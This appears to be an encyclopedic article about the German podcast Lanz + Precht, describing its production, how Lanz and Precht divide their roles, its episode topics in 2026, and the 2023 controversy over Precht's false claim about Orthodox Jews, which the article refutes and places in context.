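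### Production and audience

A fair-sized team produces the podcast, though it sounds like two friends chatting. *Lanz + Precht*, its entry on the audio platform Audible, lists a producer, two editors, a post-production specialist and two more editors at ZDF. Mhoch2 shares the production credit with ZDF and Podstars by OMR, the podcast business of a Hamburg digital-marketing company. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency also calls Lanz a co-producer.

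The podcast was originally called "Lanz & Precht", and the ampersand became a plus sign some time after April 2025. The change seems to have been cosmetic, since Lanz and Precht's *LANZ & PRECHT*, an Audible entry under the old name, lists the same credits. ZDF's podcast page, *Lanz+Precht*, also leaves out the spaces.

ZDF also puts a video version of the podcast on its YouTube channel, according to Express' *„Steile These“: Markus Lanz hat überraschende Vermutung für nächste US-Wahl*, and its news site publishes clips of about a minute.

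JTA described the podcast in 2023 as one of the most popular in Germany but gave no figure, so its audience can't be reliably compared with the talk show's. The press also follows the podcast. By July 2026, Express had published articles on a clash between the two men over pension plans and on their complaint that Germans expect the state to take care of everything, which the two called a "Lieferando mentality" after a food-delivery service.

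### How Lanz's role differs from the talk show

On the talk show Lanz mainly asks questions, though he also gives opinions, as in the October 2026 edition on AI. On the podcast he usually has no guest to question, but he keeps some of a host's duties and often opens the conversation. In April 2026, when the German media were covering a stranded whale heavily, he asked at the start of one episode, "What do you think about the rescue of Timmy the whale, Richard?" Precht answered that Germany itself was by now a kind of stranded whale, struggling from sandbank to sandbank.

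After the opening, Lanz argues as much as Precht does. In a March 2026 episode about energy, he called Germany's exit from nuclear power one of the original mistakes behind the country's many present problems. Precht contradicted him "very energetically", according to Audible's summary (2026). If Lanz said this to a Green politician on his talk show, viewers could fairly ask whether he was still interviewing. But his opinions are part of what ZDF offers on the podcast, and Precht's role is to challenge them.

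Precht is often the more sceptical of the two. In April 2026, after Péter Magyar defeated Viktor Orbán in the Hungarian election, Lanz said democracy had won and gave social media some of the credit. Precht wondered whether Magyar could fulfil his voters' hopes or would end up as "an Orbán 2.0".

Lanz also talks about what he has seen while filming. In April 2025, four months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, he said of Syria, "It hits you like a hammer." In May 2026 he was travelling through the United States to find out what might become of Donald Trump's MAGA movement without Trump. He described American politics as increasingly infantile, a huge entertainment spectacle. Precht offered a more theoretical explanation for the movement, arguing that liberalism has no convincing answer to the question of what to do with people who have lost out through progress, or feel they have. He therefore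 expected MAGA to outlast Trump.

This division of labour is sensible for two people with such different careers, but neither is a specialist in most of what they discuss. They can at least test each other's claims when they disagree, but usually nobody else is in the conversation to correct a mistake they share.

### The subjects

Audible lists these episodes for eight consecutive weeks in the spring of 2026. From April on, the dates are Thursdays, perhaps because new episodes go online around midnight.

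| Date | Number | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 238 | Energy and power | 50 min |
| 2 April | 239 | Sleep and the wish for a longer life | 51 min |
| 9 April | 240 | The Iran war and world markets | 53 min |
| 16 April | 241 | Hungary after Orbán | 49 min |
| 23 April | 242 | Criticism of Israel's government | 54 min |
| 30 April | 243 | AI in war | 59 min |
| 7 May | 244 | Attention and social media | 51 min |
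| 14 May | 245 | The MAGA movement after Trump | 65 min |

Most of the listed episodes are about foreign affairs and war. Even the energy episode started from the Iran war, since the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had cut off about 20% of the world market's oil and raised petrol prices. In the episode on 9 April, Precht looked for some good in the blockade, wondering whether dependence on global supply chains might show that wars of aggression are no longer worthwhile.

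The sleep episode is closer to the older, lighter "Markus Lanz". Precht said his greatest talent was being able to sleep anywhere, especially on trains, and the two discussed how giraffes, chinstrap penguins and albatrosses sleep. The episode about attention mixed politics with everyday life. Lanz argued that hardly any politician has understood as precisely as Trump that attention is almost the only hard currency. They also discussed what it means for children and teenagers to spend an average of 150 minutes on social networks on a normal weekday.

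Philosophy, Precht's own subject, comes up less often than one might expect. The best example of a philosophical discussion from that spring is the 20 March episode about Jürgen Habermas, who had just died at 96. According to Audible, Precht called him "Immanuel Habermas", after Immanuel Kant, for his faith in reason and the better argument. Lanz talked more about Habermas's generation, whose idealism in rebuilding Germany after the war impressed him. The two also discuss history. In an episode from early 2026, they moved from the brutal suppression of mass protests in Iran to the American political scientist Jack Goldstone, who argues that very few revolutions lead to democracy, and then to the Arab Spring and East Germany in 1989, according to Audible's summary.

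Lanz and Precht occasionally have a guest. In the summer of 2026 the actor Jan Josef Liefers joined them to discuss what would happen if the AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt. According to Audible's summary of the episode, *#258 (Sommergespräch mit Jan Josef Liefers)*, Liefers thought democracy was much more resilient than people currently imagine. Precht said he couldn't really understand the AfD, because its libertarian ideas did not fit its nationalist and authoritarian programme. Lanz stressed that by no means all of the party's sympathisers are far-right extremists. Nobody from the AfD took part, so the three were guessing at its voters' motives. One suggestion was that voting for the party is above all a feeling.

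That was number 258. At one episode a week, the count would have reached about 274 by early December 2026.

Several episodes have been about artificial intelligence. The one on 30 April 2026 covered AI in war: its part in preparing the attack on Iran, the role of the American software company Palantir and its chief executive Alexander Karp, drones that could kill people autonomously, and the lack of public debate about military AI in Germany. In July they discussed the downsides of AI in general. Lanz, just back from several weeks in the United States, offered what he called a "bold thesis": the next American election might go to the politician who promises to protect people from AI. He thought the great AI euphoria there was "completely over", even if the stock markets did not show it yet. Precht agreed that Germany tends to become enthusiastic late, but did not accept Lanz's suggestion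 that AI might be finished before it had properly begun. According to Express, he worried that people talk about AI's economic success and far too little about its other effects, which leaves them prone to fears that others can exploit. In early December they discussed whether Elon Musk misjudges what work means to people when he envisions a future in which humanoid robots replace millions of jobs and create an apparent paradise. ZDFheute's *Lanz über Musks KI-Visionen* reports that Lanz found these visions "irre irritierend" (roughly "incredibly unsettling").

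### What Precht said about Orthodox Jews

The podcast's most serious dispute was over an episode of 12 October 2023 about the war between Israel and Hamas, which had begun five days earlier. Precht said that Judaism forbids Orthodox Jews to work, "except for a few things like diamond trading and a few financial transactions". Lanz immediately agreed, saying "correct" and "accurate".

The statement is false, because Judaism doesn't forbid ultra-Orthodox Jews to work. Precht may have had in mind the many ultra-Orthodox men in Israel who study religious texts instead of taking a paid job. The part about diamonds and finance made the statement worse. As JTA explains, the stereotype of Jews who don't work, or who work only with valuables, goes back to medieval laws that kept Jews out of certain trades. Precht in effect presented a restriction imposed by Christians as a rule of Judaism.

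The Israeli embassy in Berlin responded on the Saturday after the episode, writing that people who know nothing about Judaism should keep quiet about it instead of repeating age-old antisemitic conspiracy theories. The German-Israel Society called the episode "a new low" for both men.

ZDF cut the passage from the episode and added a written explanation that complex connections had been presented in an abbreviated way that could be misleading. This was too kind to the two men, because added context would not have made the statement true.

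Precht apologised in a statement at the start of the edited episode, saying that "we greatly regret" the wording that had caused offence and that it "wasn't even remotely meant the way it was understood". The "we" presumably included Lanz, but JTA reports no separate apology from him. The journalist Moritz Post argued in the Frankfurter Rundschau that this was not an apology, because Precht regretted only that others had misunderstood him. Post did not object to criticism of religion in general, but thought that supporting it with discriminatory clichés insulted religious feelings.

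Post has a point. Precht could have said that his claim was wrong, which would have told listeners something about Judaism. Later that month he gave up the honorary professorship he had held at Leuphana University in Lüneburg since 2011, and the timing suggests a connection.

Precht had caused controversy before. JTA recalled that he had played down the threat of the coronavirus and opposed aid to Ukraine. In March 2022, days after the Russian invasion, he had argued that Ukraine could not win and should be wise enough to know when to surrender. (JTA also calls him conservative, although he supports a basic income and considers constant economic growth harmful.) Such opinions are to be expected on a podcast that advertises itself as "controversial", but the remark about Orthodox Jews was a factual claim that anyone could have checked.

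Lanz said much less than Precht, but his part is harder to explain. He had built his reputation on challenging guests' doubtful statements, yet here he confirmed one twice. Perhaps he was only being agreeable because a friend sounded confident. Nobody who worked on the episode removed the passage either. If the team was as large then as the later credits indicate, several people could have stopped it before it went online, and ZDF shares the blame.

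ZDF kept the podcast, and the two men have since returned to the subject. On 23 April 2026 they devoted an episode to how much criticism of Israel's government is possible in Germany. Precht asked why "we" are unable to recognise Palestine's existence and its right to exist. Lanz called the German position a dilemma between a moral duty to stand by the people of Israel and a commitment to international law. He concluded that it must be possible to criticise Benjamin Netanyahu's government while being ready at any time to stand up for the safety of Jews in Germany.
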